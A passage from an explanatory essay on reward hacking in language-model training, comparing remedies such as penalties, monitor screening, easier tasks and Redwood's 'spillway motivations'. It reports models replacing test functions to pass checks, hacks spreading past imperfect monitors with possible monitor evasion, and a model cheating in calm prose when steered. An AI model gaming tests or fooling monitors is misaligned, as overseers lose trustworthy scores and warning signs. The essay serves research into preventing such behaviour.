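Anthropic gives individual examples but doesn't report how many bad tasks the method found or missed, or whether hacking fell as a result. The method would miss hacks that the model carries out without any unusual internal signal. But fixing a broken task is worthwhile whatever caused the signal, even if the relief account is wrong.

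Developers could also reward a model for saying honestly that it can't do a task. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that this is hard because many companies and contractors write training tasks and may disagree about when a model should stop and ask for help. Without a consistent rule to learn, a model may keep going. The tasks that reward giving up would also have to include some that turn out to be impossible only after very long attempts.

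A simple calculation shows what such a reward has to compete with. Suppose training gives full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible and nothing for giving up on a solvable one. Let p be the chance that the task is impossible, and s the model's chance of solving it if it is possible. Reporting failure earns more on average when

p > (1 − p) × s

If s is 10%, reporting has the higher expected reward once p exceeds about 9%. On a task the model would solve only once in 64 tries, that threshold drops to about 1.5%, so too many impossible tasks could teach the model to give up on hard ones. If a hack would fool the grader 30% of the time, honest reporting has a higher expected reward than hacking only when p is above 30%. Rewarding honest reports of failure therefore works best alongside stricter graders. It also gives the model an honest way to stop when it is struggling, which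 would be useful whether or not relief matters.

### Penalising hacks or leaving them out

Researchers compared several remedies in the experiment with the replaceable test function, where a model trained without them learned to hack 79% of the time. When a monitor flagged an attempt as a hack, they either subtracted points from its score (a penalty) or excluded it from the weight update (screening).

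With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either method also programmed better than models trained on tasks without the loophole. Real monitors make mistakes, and penalties worked better than screening when they did. With an AI judge that was right only about half the time during training, penalties still gave some protection, while models learned to hack in two of three screening runs. Across all monitors, hacking ended above 20% in one penalty run and four screening runs. However, inaccurate monitors also caused legitimate answers to be penalised, which made the models worse at programming.

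The penalty run that failed had a monitor with 90% accuracy. A correct answer earned 3.5 points, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5. The penalty was 3 points, so a hack earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if not. On average, hacks earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which was more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Training therefore favoured hacking over failing. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1. Nobody needs to assume that relief helped the hacks, since the ordinary scores explain why they spread.

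Even when a perfect monitor screened out hacks, the model increasingly tried to replace the test function in answers that were also correct. Those answers didn't count as hacks under the researchers' definition, so they stayed in training and earned full marks. An unwanted habit can therefore spread by accompanying correct answers, much as 1a3orn fears desperation could. But this habit was part of the text that training reinforced, and the researchers didn't measure internal pressure.

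The benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, which gave only partial and inconsistent protection against the hacking itself. Penalties are the best supported of these remedies, and the case for them doesn't depend on whether shortcuts relieve pressure. The main danger of penalties is that the model learns to fool the monitor. In runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish, although there were too few runs to be sure that the models were evading them.

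### Easier training tasks

If models become desperate because training tasks are too hard, developers could choose easier tasks. *We need to RL less* suggests tasks that a model passes about once in four tries, rather than once in 64. It argues that very hard tasks keep a model from caring about anything except its score.

The change would also make groups of attempts more likely to include an honest success alongside any shortcuts. When the model succeeds honestly once in 64 tries, about 88% of groups of eight attempts contain no honest pass, compared with 10% when it succeeds once in four. Groups without an honest pass are the most vulnerable to scoring flaws that reward shortcuts.

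Prime Intellect's results offer some support that doesn't depend on pressure, since the planted hack spread most slowly when the model could steadily improve at the visible task. But tasks can also be too easy. When the visible score depended only on the easiest rule, which the model already satisfied, "silver" appeared in half of its answers after 47 steps, almost as fast as when the rules were too hard for the model to satisfy. These results don't establish that a pass rate of one in four is best.

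The obvious drawback of lowering pressure in training is reduced capability. Commenters on *We need to RL less* doubted that companies would give up the persistence that makes models useful. One described asking Claude Fable how a video game mechanic worked. When the model found no answer online, it downloaded the game's decompiled source code and worked out the answer.

Another commenter used invented numbers to explain what researchers would need to measure. Suppose an easier task teaches a tenth as much as a hard one but does only a hundredth of the harm. A company could then train on ten times as many easy tasks and get the same capability with a tenth of the harm. If the harm fell only in proportion to the learning, switching to easier tasks would have no benefit. The commenter knew of no study that settles which is true, so easier tasks are a less certain choice than better graders.

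### Giving hacks a harmless motive

Redwood Research assumes that some training tasks will reward hacks whatever developers do. It proposes giving the model a harmless reason to hack, which it calls a spillway motivation, after the channels that let excess water safely past a dam. This motivation would be a desire only for a high score on the current task. After training, developers would satisfy it by promising the model full marks whatever it does, so that its other motives guide its behaviour. Redwood compares the desire to hunger, which stops driving behaviour once satisfied.

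*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a first test with Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers trained the model on documents about an AI with this motive, then on answers to 200 problems in which the AI reasoned that its wish was unsatisfied and decided to hack. They then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with one wrong test each, under a prompt saying that the wish was still unsatisfied. When a new prompt promised full marks, the model hacked about 10% of the time, compared with about 100% when it was trained without the 200 worked examples.

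Inoculation prompting gave about 50% with the best general instruction and about 0% with an instruction that named the exact hack. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those models had no extra training before reinforcement learning. Naming the hack also has limited use, since developers who know about a hack in advance can often detect and penalise it.

This is the closest anyone has come to outcome devaluation in a language model, because the researchers satisfied a motivation and hacking fell. However, the motivation was to get a score, not to relieve pressure. The model may also have simply learned to hack under one prompt and not the other. Readers commenting on *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* asked for a control in which the two prompts differ by only a few words.

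The model also seems not to have learned the intended motive. When unsatisfied, it still hacked on simple problems with correct tests, although an honest answer would have scored just as well. Redwood acknowledges that satisfying the wish wouldn't stop hacks that have become reflexes. Hacking under pressure might be such a reflex. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* adds that a satisfied model might try less hard. The proposal could work even if relief isn't rewarding, but it is too early to rely on it.

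### Why penalising distress could backfire

Penalising a model for expressing distress could teach it to stop writing about its frustration without making it any less frustrated. Developers would then lose a warning sign, and the internal state could still lead to shortcuts. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated in calm prose when steered towards desperation.

A penalty for distress would also create the reward for relief that the relief account proposes. On an impossible task where the grader gives every attempt a zero, hacks that sound relieved would outscore honest failures that sound frustrated. GRPO would then strengthen the hacks, as if the developers had added a small bonus for relief. Penalising the internal "desperate" reading instead would have the same effect and would also encourage the model to evade the probe. Anthropic avoids both problems by keeping its internal readings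 out of the training signal.

A less risky idea is to change how a model responds to failure. The researchers who proposed the two requirements for welfare experiments suggest training a model on documents that present a single failure as tolerable and useful for learning. They would then steer this model and a copy without the training towards a bad state, and compare the two models' confidence, backtracking, refusals, tone and ability to notice failure. They haven't reported results.

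Even if this worked, it might only delay hacking while a loophole remained. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, a rewarded word that started in 7.8% of the model's stories reached half of them after 11 training steps, and one that started in 0.3% took 45 steps. A calmer model might find the list-summing trick less often, but if the tests keep rewarding the trick, training can still make it common.
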